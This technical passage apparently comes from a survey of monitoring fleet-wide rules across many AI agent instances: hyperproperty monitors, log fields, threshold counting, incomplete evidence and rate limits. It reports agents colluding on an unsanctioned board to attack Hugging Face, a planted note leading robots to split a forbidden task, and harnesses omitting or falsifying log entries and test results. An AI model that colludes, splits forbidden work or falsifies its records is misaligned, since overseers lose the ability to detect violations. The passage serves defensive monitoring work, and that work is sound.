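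The difference arises because a small graph can contain far more traces than states. A chain of 20 forks, each with two branches that rejoin before the next fork, has 61 states but $2^{20}$ (about a million) traces. In a tree, each trace has its own endpoint, so the number of traces can't exceed the number of states. An operator who wants to check rule (c) every night should therefore store the log as a tree, even if it takes more disk space.

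The L-completeness result for checking a tree concerns working memory, not speed, and it doesn't count the space taken up by the log itself. A program can check a pair of traces by keeping two pointers into the log, and for 30,000 traces, 15 bits are enough to identify the trace a pointer is on. But the program still has to move the pointers through all the pairs.

### Combining verdicts instead of traces

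Some fleet rules, such as "at least one instance never takes the deployment credential", can be checked without comparing traces. Each instance can have its own small monitor that reports when the instance takes the credential, and the fleet has broken the rule once every monitor has reported.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties with Circuits* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2022) generalises this design. Each trace has ordinary monitors, and a circuit of "and" and "or" gates combines their verdicts. A fleet of 30,000 instances then needs 30,000 monitors for each condition, rather than one for every pair of instances. The circuit's depth depends on the formula, not the fleet's size, so each event adds only a constant delay if the instances' own machines share the work.

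Aceto and colleagues prove that these circuits give no wrong verdicts and detect every violation, if the set of traces is finite and fixed. They report no experiments. The main restriction is that each quantified condition may mention only one trace, which excludes rules (a), (c) and (d) as written for separate traces. They suggest letting the monitors exchange information in rounds as a possible extension, which would require more communication.

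### Replacing a search with a constructed trace

Chalupa and colleagues also reduce the number of combinations by using a generator to construct missing traces. Their algorithm works through the quantifiers from left to right and starts a separate monitor for each choice of traces. If a generator supplies the last trace, the monitor doesn't have to search the stored traces for it.

Their secrecy test on C and C++ programs shows the effect. The test requires that for any two observed runs, there is a third with the public behaviour of the first and the secret inputs of the second. 200 observed runs give 40,000 ordered pairs and up to 8 million triples. The generator analyses the program to find the third run directly. This cut the time from 3.4 to 0.09 seconds on one program, but raised it from 8.5 to 24.6 seconds on another because the analysis had many paths to explore.

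A generator can also become the bottleneck as traces get longer. In another test, four processes added numbers to a shared queue and removed them, and the generator searched for an order in which these overlapping operations could have happened one at a time. A trace of 800 events took 2 seconds, and one of 2,400 took 25 seconds. At 3,200 events, the monitor exceeded its 30-second limit.

For a fleet of AI instances, the generator might run the model again with the same authorised input. Two extra runs for each of 30,000 instances would require 60,000 comparisons instead of 450 million. But comparing two short records takes microseconds, while running a language model can take seconds or minutes, so the extra runs could easily take more computing time than the comparisons they avoid.

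### Runs that move at different speeds

All the RVHyper figures above assume that traces advance in lockstep. When instances work at different speeds, comparing them step by step can produce false alarms and miss real violations.

Suppose two instances receive the same request and receipt at step 0. One grants the refund at step 1, and the other looks up the order first and grants it at step 2. At step 1 their inputs agree but only one has produced an output, so the monitor reports a violation even though the answers are the same. Now suppose one instance receives the receipt at step 1 and the other at step 2. The inputs differ at step 1, so the automaton moves to *settled*, and the monitor does not report a violation even if one instance later grants the refund and the other refuses.

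Chalupa and Henzinger (2023), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties With Prefix Transducers*, propose monitors that can read different numbers of events from different traces in one step. A prefix transducer matches the beginnings of several traces against patterns similar to regular expressions and writes the result as one or more new traces. A pattern such as "any number of tool calls, then an answer" would line up the two refunds above. Chalupa and Henzinger tested the approach on an asynchronous version of observational determinism.

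A monitor can also ignore immediate repetitions, as the logic that Chalupa and colleagues use for many of their tests allows, so that the outputs "none, none, grant" and "none, grant" count as equal. This works for rule (d) if only the order of inputs and outputs matters. It would be wrong for rule (b), because two consecutive charges of one unit would look like a single charge. Rule (a) also needs the original timing, because traces with their pauses removed no longer show whether both instances held the credential at the same moment.

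## What a central log must record

The monitors described so far work from an existing log. An operator has to choose what the log records before the fleet starts, because nobody can add a missing field to events already logged. The four example rules determine which fields the log needs. For some rules, most of the data can stay on the machines where the instances run.

### The fields each rule needs

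A field is necessary for checking a rule if, without that field, a fleet that follows the rule and a fleet that breaks it could produce the same log. No monitor could then return the right verdict for both fleets. The table applies this test to seven fields.

| Missing field | Rules affected | Two histories that produce the same log |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identity | (a), (c), (d) | Three instances take the credential, or one instance requests it three times |
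| Responsible account | all four, if several fleets share a log | One fleet spends 16 units, or two fleets spend 8 each |
| Time or order | (a), (b), (c) | Three instances hold the credential at once, or one after another |
| Type of action | all four | Instance 8 approves a deployment, or rejects it |
| Charged amount | (b) | Eleven charges of 1 unit each, or of half a unit each |
| Deployment number | (c) | Instance 8 approves the version that instance 5 deploys, or an older one |
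| Authorised input and output | (d) | Two instances answer the same request differently, or answer different requests |

Rule (b) doesn't need instance identities, because only the total matters. Rule (d) needs them only to match each output with its input, and a request number would also do that. An ordinary invoice lists accounts, dates and amounts, so an operator could use it to check rule (b) but not the other three.

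The log must also contain *every* relevant event, which common monitoring tools don't guarantee. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for AI agents to report their state to a server. It notes that existing tools often sample their records or export them at intervals, so a state that lasts a few seconds between two exports never appears. The log could therefore miss a third holder of the credential who had it only briefly. The draft protocol instead requires agents to report every change of state with a sequence number, and the server adds each report to a history that it never overwrites.

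Gosmar and colleagues also distinguish records of who claimed to act from records of who was observed acting. Their format stores the source of each statement and lets a guardrail's or operator's statement about an agent override the agent's own. For rule (c), "instance 5 reports that instance 8 approved" is much weaker evidence than an approval that the deployment system received directly from instance 8. The safest place to record an event is therefore the service that carries out the action. If one server issues the credential, its records form a joint log for rule (a), so the instances don't have to report anything.

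The draft excludes prompts and replies by design, so a log in this format isn't enough to check rule (d). The draft is version 0.1 of a proposal that no standards body has endorsed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

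One agent's record could have revealed that the board existed, so a monitor on a single instance could have raised an alarm if someone had written a rule against using such a board. But no single record can show that 700 agents took part. To get that number, an investigator has to join the records of the whole fleet and count distinct instances, which requires the identity field in the table above.

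METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. A log of only identities, times and action types can't support a conclusion about motives, so an operator who wants to know why a fleet broke a rule has to log far more than the monitor needs to detect the violation.

According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, on 16 July. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI lacked records or had records that nobody had joined. Either way, joining records a week after the attack would have been too late to stop it.

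### Counting towards a limit

For rule (b), the instances don't have to send every charge to one place. *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, by Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, studies a coordinator that watches a total across $k$ sites. If the coordinator must have the exact total at every moment, the sites must report every unit. Detecting only when the total approaches a limit $\tau$ requires much less communication. The coordinator must raise an alarm by the time the total reaches $\tau$, but not while it is at or below $(1-\varepsilon)\tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the margin the operator accepts.

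The protocol runs in rounds:

1. The coordinator takes half of the budget not yet accounted for and divides it equally among the $k$ instances.
2. Each instance adds up its own spending and sends a one-bit signal whenever it has used up a share. Anything left over counts towards its next signal.
3. After $k$ signals, the coordinator announces the next round, in which the share is half as large.

With rounds numbered from 0, the share in round $i$ is $\tau/(2^{i+1}k)$. For 100 instances and a limit of 100,000 units, the first share is 500 units, and the rounds proceed as follows:

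| Round | Share per signal | Spending accounted for at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 250 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 125 | 87,500 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 93,750 |
| 4 | 31.25 | 96,875 |
| 5 | 15.625 | 98,437.5 |
| 6 | 7.8125 | 99,218.75 |

The fleet can't pass the limit unnoticed during these rounds. When round 0 ends, the signals account for 50,000 units. Each of the 100 instances has spent less than 500 units since its last signal, so unreported spending is below 50,000 and the true total is below 100,000. The same argument works in later rounds, because the unaccounted budget and the possible unreported spending both halve each time. This argument assumes that charges are small and that signals arrive before the next charge. A single charge of 60,000 units could take the total past the limit before any signal arrives.

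If the operator accepts a margin of 1 percent, the coordinator can raise the alarm after round 6. By then it has received 700 signals and sent 700 announcements, a total of 1,400 messages, compared with about 100,000 if the sites had reported every unit. *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (Cormode, 2012) describes how to get an exact count: the rounds continue until the remaining budget is smaller than the number of sites, and then the sites report each unit. The exact count takes ten rounds and about 2,100 messages here.

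With a fixed margin $\varepsilon$, monitoring $k$ instances takes $O(k\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits of communication, regardless of the limit. A fleet of 100 with a limit of 100 million units would also need only 1,400 messages. Cormode and colleagues prove that no deterministic protocol can do much better. In their randomised version, instances signal only some of the time, and the number of bits doesn't depend on $k$ either. But it grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is already 10,000 for a margin of 1 percent, so randomising would reduce communication only for a much larger fleet.

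The coordinator saves messages by tracking the total only loosely. When round 0 ends, the fleet may have spent anywhere from 50,000 to almost 100,000 units. An operator who always wants the total to within 1 percent needs more messages. *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting* (Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer, 2025) describes an older method in which each site reports whenever its own count grows by a fraction $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes about 29,000 messages if 100 instances each spend 1,000 units, one unit at a time.

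Randomised protocols can also track a running total with fewer messages, but some lose accuracy when spending depends on the published total. Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this for a 2012 protocol in which a site occasionally reports its exact count and the server adds a correction for the spending it expects to have happened since. An attacker sends events to one site until the published total changes, then moves to the next. Each abandoned site has just reported, so the server's correction for it is too high, and the errors add up across sites.

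A fleet could produce this pattern without any intent to deceive, for example if each instance stops spending when it sees the total rise. This attack makes the total look too high, so the operator would stop the fleet early instead of letting it overspend. In Cohen and colleagues' fix, the server collects exact counts from all sites at the start of each round, then adds the same fixed amount to its estimate for every signal, whichever site sends it, so moving between sites no longer biases the estimate. Deterministic protocols, including the one with rounds above, don't have this weakness.

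Threshold counting suits rule (b) because spending only goes up and the instances' totals can be added together. A monitor for rule (a) needs a record of every time an instance takes or returns a credential, because the number of holders can also go down and the limit of two is so small that every change matters. Checking rules (c) and (d) requires matching particular events with each other, which can't be done with a signal that only means "another 500 units".

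Each machine can still keep its own detailed charges, and the operator can collect them after an alarm to find out who spent what.

### Monitors that send each other events

For rules that compare events, an operator can do without a central log if the monitors exchange messages. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) assigns one monitor to each trace. At every step, each monitor reads its own instance's event and exchanges it with the monitors of the traces being compared. In the earlier refund example, the monitors for instances 1 and 3 would exchange "refund", then "receipt", and finally "grant" and "refuse". Both could then detect that the same input led to different outputs.

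A monitor has to send even the events that settle its own part of the comparison, because other monitors could otherwise wait forever for its message. Aceto and colleagues prove that their decentralised monitors return the same verdicts as a central monitor with access to all traces, and that they detect every violation. The proof covers formulas whose trace quantifiers all come before any repeated condition, and that set a deadline for anything they require to happen.

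This design fixes the number of traces, so no new instance can appear later and supply a missing approval. The monitors can therefore detect violations of rule (c). A fleet that starts new instances during the day doesn't have a fixed number of traces, and Aceto and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also assume that all traces advance in lockstep, and they haven't yet built a tool.

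Decentralised monitors can require far more communication than a central log. If a rule compares every pair of 100 instances, each event has to reach 99 other monitors, so there are at least 9,900 deliveries per step, compared with 100 for a central log. Aceto and colleagues argue that local monitors offer better privacy. This is true when a rule compares only a few traces, but under rule (d) every monitor would receive the inputs and outputs of the entire fleet.

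### What an agent can decide from its own past

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) avoids extra messages by using only information that reaches an agent anyway. An event is in an agent's causal past if it happened earlier on that agent, or if a chain of messages leads from the event to the agent. A formula in causal past logic can refer to another agent's latest event in this causal past, and to that other agent's earlier events.

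To evaluate such formulas, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts how many events of every other agent are in its causal past. It also stores the latest values it has received from each of them. Every message carries a copy of both. The receiver compares the message's clock with its own and keeps the newer information, so an old message that arrives late can't overwrite a recent result.

Bollig's example is a team of agents that reviews software. A Committer agent may merge a change only if the latest test result it can see is a pass for the version it is about to merge. Suppose the tests pass, a further check then fails, and the Committer decides before the failure report arrives. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so a monitor reading that log would block the merge, even though the Committer's own check allows it.

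Both monitors are correct, because they check different rules. The first rule is "no merge after a failure", and the second is "no merge after a failure that the Committer could know about". An operator who wants to keep faulty software out of service needs the first rule. The second is fairer for judging whether the Committer did anything wrong, and it is the only one the Committer can check by itself when it merges.

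Bollig proves that an agent's local result matches the meaning of the formula at that event, and a proof assistant has checked the central argument. In a test with four agents, checking the review rule took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In another test, the added data grew from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message as the number of agents rose from 2 to 32. If it kept growing in proportion, a fleet of 30,000 would add about 16 megabytes to every message, so the method suits teams much better than large fleets.

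Rule (c) fits this approach well. Before instance 5 deploys, it can check whether its causal past includes another instance's approval of that deployment, and wait if it doesn't. The check may block a deployment whose approval is still in transit, but it never allows an unapproved one, as long as the instances' monitors report accurately.

For rules (a) and (b), an instance can use its causal past to prove a breach but not to rule one out. In the earlier example, the two instances that spent 6 units each would still both go ahead if neither had received a message from the other. To prevent this, something outside the two instances has to add up their charges.

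### Private content and missing instances

Rule (d) is the most intrusive of the four because its log contains what people asked and what the instances answered. An operator can reduce this exposure by replacing each text with a keyed fingerprint, a short code computed from the text and a secret key. Identical texts produce identical codes, so a monitor can still find identical inputs that received different outputs.

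Two requests that mean the same thing but use different words get different fingerprints, so a program must first reduce each request to a standard form. Fingerprints also prevent anyone from checking a surprising result against the original text. In the scheduling assistant audit described earlier, Pandey and colleagues needed the raw outputs to discover that an apparent leak was only a difference in phrasing.

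A log is worth stealing even if it contains no text. The records for rules (a) and (c) show which instances can release software and who approves their work, which would help anyone planning an attack. When all these records are in one place, a thief also has to break into only one system. With threshold counting, the coordinator holds little more than the instances' spending signals, and their detailed charges stay on separate machines.

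If several companies run the instances, they need common identifiers and an agreed clock to merge their logs. They may also refuse to show each other their customers' requests. To track a shared budget, they could use threshold counting with each company as one site, so that each reveals only how often it has used up a share. But the coordinator would have to trust their counts, because it couldn't distinguish a company that under-reports its use from one that uses less.

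A developer can't monitor a limit across all copies of a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who has the weights can run instances on their own computers without telling the developer. A bank or cloud provider that serves these instances can record what they do on its own systems, but it may be unable to tell which model sent a request. A fleet-wide limit can therefore cover only the instances whose actions pass through systems that somebody has agreed to log.

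### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

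These duties don't apply yet. According to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

The Act's logging articles apply to each high-risk system separately, so they don't require a joint log across deployments. Each company keeps only the logs it controls, and two companies that use the same model don't have to merge their records or align their clocks. A provider that runs many instances as one system might have to log events from all of them, but Article 12 prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification. A log could therefore satisfy the Act without the instance identities that rule (a) needs. Many fleets of coding agents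 may not count as high-risk, in which case these articles don't apply to them.

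## Verdicts when part of the log is missing

Suppose at 3 p.m. the joint log contains 6 units of charges from instance 1 and nothing from instance 2. Instance 2 may have spent nothing today, or the network may have lost its report of spending 6 units, which would put the fleet over the limit in rule (b). The central monitor has received the same messages in both cases.

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies what a monitor can conclude when reports are missing. In its model, an attacker or a bad network can delay, reorder or drop messages and can cut an instance off completely, but nobody can forge or alter an event, so every charge that reaches the monitor really happened. If the received charges total more than 10 units, the monitor can return "violation" no matter how many reports are missing, because further charges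 only raise the total. If they total 6 units, they show only that the fleet has spent at least 6.

The monitor in this model checks whether the fleet has broken the rule so far. An all-clear means that it hasn't, which is weaker than the earlier verdict "satisfaction" because the fleet may still overspend before midnight. "Unknown" previously meant that future events could still decide the verdict, but here it means that the deciding events may already have happened without reaching the monitor.

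### Sound, decisive and available

Kekatos and colleagues define three properties that an operator would want:

- A monitor is sound, as before, if it never returns a wrong verdict.
- It is decisive if it never returns "unknown".
- It is available if it answers by every deadline.

They prove that no monitor can have all three properties if a violation can depend on events from two or more instances. This result, which they call a trilemma, applies to rules where every violation leaves finite, permanent proof, such as rule (b) without refunds.

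The proof compares two situations. For rule (b), with an answer due at 3 p.m., they could be these:

| | Lost report | Idle instance |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | spends 6, report arrives | spends 6, report arrives |
| Instance 2 | spends 6, report doesn't arrive | spends nothing |
| True total | 12 | 6 |
| Total received | 6 | 6 |
| Correct answer | violation | all-clear |

The monitor receives the same information whether instance 2's report was lost or instance 2 was idle, so it returns the same verdict in both cases. To be available and decisive, it must return either "all clear" or "violation" by 3 p.m. "All clear" is wrong if the report was lost, and "violation" is wrong if instance 2 was idle, so a monitor that is available and decisive can't also be sound.

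For other rules, we take a set of events that proves a violation and from which no event can be removed without losing the proof. If we suppress all events from one instance that contributed to the set, the remaining events no longer prove a violation, and the argument continues as before. The theorem still holds if idle instances must send a message such as "nothing spent", because the network could delay that message past the deadline too.

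The theorem does rely on three assumptions:

- The evidence is spread over several instances. If one instance's events always settled the question, a monitor on that instance could answer without using the network.
- Messages can take arbitrarily long. If every message were certain to arrive within five seconds, five seconds of silence would show that the instance had sent nothing.
- The monitor has a deadline. Without one, it could wait for the missing reports, but an operator who wants to stop an overspend can't wait indefinitely.

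If these assumptions hold, the operator must give up one of the three properties. Kekatos and colleagues give up decisiveness and let the monitor return "unknown". To get definite verdicts as well, the operator needs a way to tell when the evidence is complete.

### Accounting for missing events

The simplest way to detect missing events is for each instance to number its events. If the monitor holds events 3 and 5 from instance 2 but not event 4, then event 4 happened and is missing. This check never raises a false alarm, although it can't show whether event 4 is lost or just late.

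A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict despite a gap in the log. *POLIMON* (Klaedtke, 2024) describes a monitor with this same gap. It can report one violation because nothing in event 4 could undo it, but it has to withhold another verdict that event 4 might change. Under rule (b), if events 3 and 5 are charges of 6 units each, the fleet has overspent whatever event 4 contains. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) develops a logic for such cases, which guarantees that filling a gap never overturns a definite verdict. The paper's monitor can therefore report a violation immediately, without waiting to put late messages in order.

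A monitor can't use sequence numbers alone to detect the loss of an instance's *last* event. If instance 2 makes charges 1 to 5 and then stops, and the network loses charge 5, the monitor receives an unbroken sequence from 1 to 4. Each instance therefore sends a periodic report with the highest number it has used and the current time. A report of "5, at 3 p.m." shows that charge 5 is missing. Instances must send these reports even when they are idle. Kekatos and colleagues prove that if an instance sends nothing during a period, no sound monitor can confirm that a rule held during that period if the instance could have helped to break it. One short report per instance per period is enough, however many events there are.

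The periodic report may itself fail to arrive, so the monitor needs its own clock to detect that a report is overdue. A timing signal from the instance wouldn't work, because whatever cuts off the instance also cuts off the signal. The operator has to choose a time limit that balances false reports of silence against slow detection. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in 300 simulated robot missions with unreliable communications. A limit of 2 seconds produced about 2.9 false reports per mission, and a limit of 5 seconds about 0.5. A limit of 10 seconds produced none, but the monitor then took about 9 seconds to detect a jammed robot.

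If any relevant instance has a gap in its numbering or an overdue report, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of an all-clear. Violation verdicts do not change. A false report that an instance is silent therefore leads only to an unnecessary "unknown". How a spending control should act while the verdict is "unknown" is a separate decision.

The monitor can still miss a gap, because an instance that lost its connection two seconds ago isn't overdue yet and its record looks complete. To avoid a false all-clear, the monitor can report compliance only up to the time for which it has accounted for every instance, which Kekatos and colleagues call the evidence frontier. If the records of three instances are complete up to 2:59, 2:57 and 2:40 p.m., the monitor can report that the fleet kept to its limit until 2:40. If the third instance sends nothing more, the frontier stays at 2:40, and the report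 remains true but becomes less useful over time.

This could be a serious problem for a large fleet. Suppose each report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being late. With four instances, all reports arrive on time in 99.6 percent of periods. With 30,000 instances, about 30 reports are late in a typical period, so at least one late report is almost always holding up the frontier.

For rule (b), the monitor can often avoid the wait by using simple arithmetic, although Kekatos and colleagues don't discuss this. If the fleet has reported 7 units and an independent control stops each of the 30 late instances from spending more than 0.05 units before its next report, the true total is at most 8.5. The monitor can then give an all-clear without waiting for the missing reports.

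### Starts, stops and collectors

The monitor can detect an overdue report only from an instance on its list of expected senders. A new instance that isn't on the list can spend money while every other record looks complete. If the list still includes an instance that ended at noon, the frontier stays at noon.

Kekatos and colleagues prove that even a perfect test of which instances are reachable wouldn't solve this problem, because an instance that has ended and one that an attacker has cut off are both unreachable. Their remedy is to log every start and stop as a numbered event, sent with the same protections as other events. The record of a stop includes the instance's last sequence number, so the monitor can check that no earlier event is missing. An instance that crashes can't write this record. The program that manages the fleet could write it instead, but it may not have the instance's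 last number.

The test used simulated robots that each had to watch one of four sectors. In some missions a robot left and nobody took over its sector, and in others an attacker jammed a robot that was still watching. A monitor that treated long silence as a departure gave 24 false all-clears. A monitor that treated it as jamming returned "unknown" on 27 checks that a record of the departure would have settled. When departures were logged, the monitor made neither mistake, and it still returned "unknown" when a robot was jammed.

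Events can also be lost between the instances and the monitor. In Kekatos and colleagues' design, instances send their events to a nearby collector, which forwards them. Suppose the collector assigns the sequence numbers. It numbers ten charges and forwards the first six, but its machine is destroyed before it can forward the other four. A replacement collector starts a new sequence, so the monitor receives two unbroken sequences and nothing shows that four charges are missing. If the instances had numbered the charges themselves, their next reports would have revealed the gap.

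Until those reports arrive, a monitor that gives verdicts for the present moment can still give a false all-clear. Kekatos and colleagues simulated the destruction of a collector at six different times. The table shows the runs in which instances deleted events as soon as the collector confirmed receipt:

| Who numbers events | Verdict applies up to | Runs with a false all-clear | Checks during which the loss stayed hidden |
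|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | the present | 6 of 6 | 22 |
| Instance | the present | 6 of 6 | 7 |
| Instance | the evidence frontier | 0 of 6 | 0 |

With the evidence frontier, verdicts lagged behind the present by 4.3 checks on average. When the test was repeated with real messaging software and the collector's process was killed, the monitor with the frontier again gave no false all-clears. The other two configurations gave false all-clears in four to six of their six runs.

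None of these measures recovers the lost charges. In every run in the table, no copy of the missing events remained, so the monitor could never settle the verdict. When instances instead kept each event until the central monitor confirmed receipt, they could resend lost events, and the monitor settled the verdict in every run.

### What the swarm experiments found

The main experiments used a simulated surveillance mission with three drones and one ground vehicle, each directed by a language model. An attacker planted a note instructing the models to divide a forbidden task among the robots. Each robot's actions were permitted individually, but together the robots broke three rules by collecting a complete set of intelligence about a protected site, exceeding a joint limit on radio transmissions and entering a sensitive zone without authorisation.

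Kekatos and colleagues replayed this attack with no fault, with one lost report and with one jammed robot, which gives nine incidents to detect:

| Monitor | Violations reported | "Unknown" | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on each robot | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Central monitor without completeness checks | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Central monitor with the full protocol | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The full protocol detected no more violations than the simpler central monitor, but it replaced three false all-clears with "unknown". The result for the separate checks is partly due to the scoring. Those checks contained no rule about the swarm as a whole, yet the researchers counted "every robot complies" as an all-clear for the mission.

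Another test resembles rule (b). Four robots shared a budget of 900 bytes, and each transmitted 300, for a total of 1,200. If one robot's reports don't arrive, the monitor counts only 900 bytes, which is within the budget. The simpler central monitor gave a false all-clear both when a report was lost and when a robot was jammed, while the full protocol gave no false all-clears.

The sequence numbers and the clock protect against different faults. In the nine-incident test, removing the check for gaps in the sequence numbers led to one false all-clear after the lost report, and removing the clock led to two after the jamming.

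Kekatos and colleagues also measured how much each robot has to send. They assumed 24 bytes for a periodic report and varied what else the robots transmitted:

| What each robot sends | Bytes per period | False all-clears | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events and the periodic report | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half of the events and the periodic report | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Only the periodic report | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
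| All events, no periodic report | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Leaving out the periodic report cut traffic by less than 7 percent but made about a third of the verdicts false all-clears. With only the report, the monitor gave no false all-clears but never detected the violation, because this rule depends on which pieces of intelligence each robot had collected.

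Rule (b) needs less detail, so each instance could just add its total spending since midnight to the periodic report. The next report to arrive would then make up for any charges lost before it. The same change would improve the threshold counting described earlier. If a signal means "another 500 units" and the network loses it, the coordinator's count stays 500 units too low. The next signal would correct this error if each one gave the number of shares used so far.

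These experiments were small. The swarm had four robots, and a 1,000-node test used an artificial trace and measured only speed. The tests of membership, collectors and bandwidth ran the real monitor code but simulated the transport, apart from the repeated collector test. The correct answers came from essentially the same rule code applied to the complete trace, so the tests can't reveal a badly written rule. The zeros are consistent with the proofs, but they don't measure how often such a monitor would fail in practice.

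### When instances write their own logs

All of these remedies assume that no instance falsifies its record. Suppose instance 2 spends 6 units and never records the charge. The charge gets no number, so it leaves no gap in the numbering. The highest number in the periodic report matches the events received, the report arrives on time, and the frontier advances. Every completeness check passes, and the monitor gives a false all-clear.

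In the swarm experiments, the planted note could mislead the language models but not the separate code that recorded the robots' actions. In an AI agent, the corresponding code is the harness, which calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happened. The separation between the model and the harness may be weak. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file, which malicious tools can overwrite. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to overwrite it too.

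*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a log written only by the audited party can never establish compliance. For any history in which the party complied, there is another in which it committed a violation and didn't record it. The log is the same in both, so no sound auditor can confirm compliance from it. The log can still prove a violation if the party recorded one.

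Digital signatures don't change this result, and neither do hash chains, which link each entry to the previous one so that later edits are visible. Both protect only recorded entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but comparison with a separate record kept outside the harness exposed every falsification. They also used language models to read the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

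Logs can be incomplete without any attack. In 19 of 28 runs, the log of an unmodified SWE-agent harness omitted tool calls that the model had requested. The harness had rejected the replies containing those calls and logged neither the replies nor the rejections. If rule (b) covers the cost of using the model, the missing replies matter because the operator still pays for them.

The remedy is a second record from a system that the instance doesn't control. For rule (b), that system could belong to the payment processor or the model provider. Kekatos and colleagues tried this with robots that had a budget of 900 bytes, transmitted 1,200 in total and reported 800. A monitor that relied on the robots' reports concluded that they were within budget, but an independent radio sensor revealed the breach. When the researchers jammed the sensor, the monitor returned "unknown".

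A second record covers only what passes through the system that writes it. In one experiment by Dai and colleagues, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the outside record of messages to the model contained the same false result. Only a separate record of the programs that had run exposed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change. A payment service can't count money that an instance spends through another account, so the operator has to block other ways to spend. The service's reports can also get lost on their way to the monitor, so the operator also needs sequence numbers, periodic reports and a clock.

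## API quotas and rate limits as aggregate limits

A service that keeps its own record of what instances do can also refuse their requests. Companies that sell access to AI models through an API (application programming interface) already do this by counting each customer's requests and rejecting those beyond the customer's limit. A quota caps how much of a counted unit an account may use or hold, and a rate limit caps how much it may use per period. Both apply to the combined total for all instances using the account.

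### Four ways to count

The simplest method is the fixed window, which resets a counter to zero at the start of every minute, day or month. If the limit is 60 requests a minute, a fleet can send 60 requests at 12:00:59 and another 60 at 12:01:00. Neither minute exceeds its limit, but 120 requests pass within about a second. A one-minute interval can never contain more than twice the limit, because it overlaps at most two windows.

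Longer windows have the same weakness. According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, Build tier customers can spend at most $1,000 per calendar month, and the count restarts at midnight UTC on the first of each month. Such a customer's fleet could spend $1,000 on 31 August and another $1,000 on 1 September.

A sliding window always covers the last 60 seconds, so no minute can contain more than 60 requests. The exact version has to store the time of every recent request. An approximate version stores only two counts, for the current and the previous minute, and assumes that the previous minute's requests arrived at an even pace. If 60 requests passed at 12:00:59, then at 12:01:15 this version counts three-quarters of them, or 45, and allows 15 more. This prevents a second burst, but by 12:01:58 the limiter may have admitted 58 requests since 12:01:00, for a total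 of 118 in 59 seconds, almost twice the limit.

A token bucket holds permits, up to a fixed capacity, and refills at a steady rate. (These permits are the "tokens" in the name. They have nothing to do with the tokens that language models process, which are short pieces of text.) Each request uses up one permit, and a request that finds the bucket empty fails. Take a bucket that holds 10 permits and gains one per second:

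| Time | Permits available | Requests | Admitted | Refused | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 s | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 s | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 s | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

By 20 seconds the bucket has gained 16 permits since the previous burst, but it can't hold more than 10.

In any $t$ seconds, a bucket with capacity $C$ and refill rate $r$ admits at most $C + rt$ requests. The bucket in the table therefore admits at most 70 requests in a minute. With a capacity of 60, it would admit up to 120, as many as the fixed window. Anthropic uses token buckets and warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second. A short burst can then fail even if the fleet has sent far fewer than 60 requests that minute.

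By the same formula, a token bucket guarantees rule (b)'s limit of 10 units in any 24 hours only if its capacity and daily refill add up to no more than 10. With a capacity of 5 and a refill of 5 a day, the fleet can sustain only 5 units a day, half of its intended budget. A sliding window would let it use 10 units every day, but the counter would have to store each charge for 24 hours.

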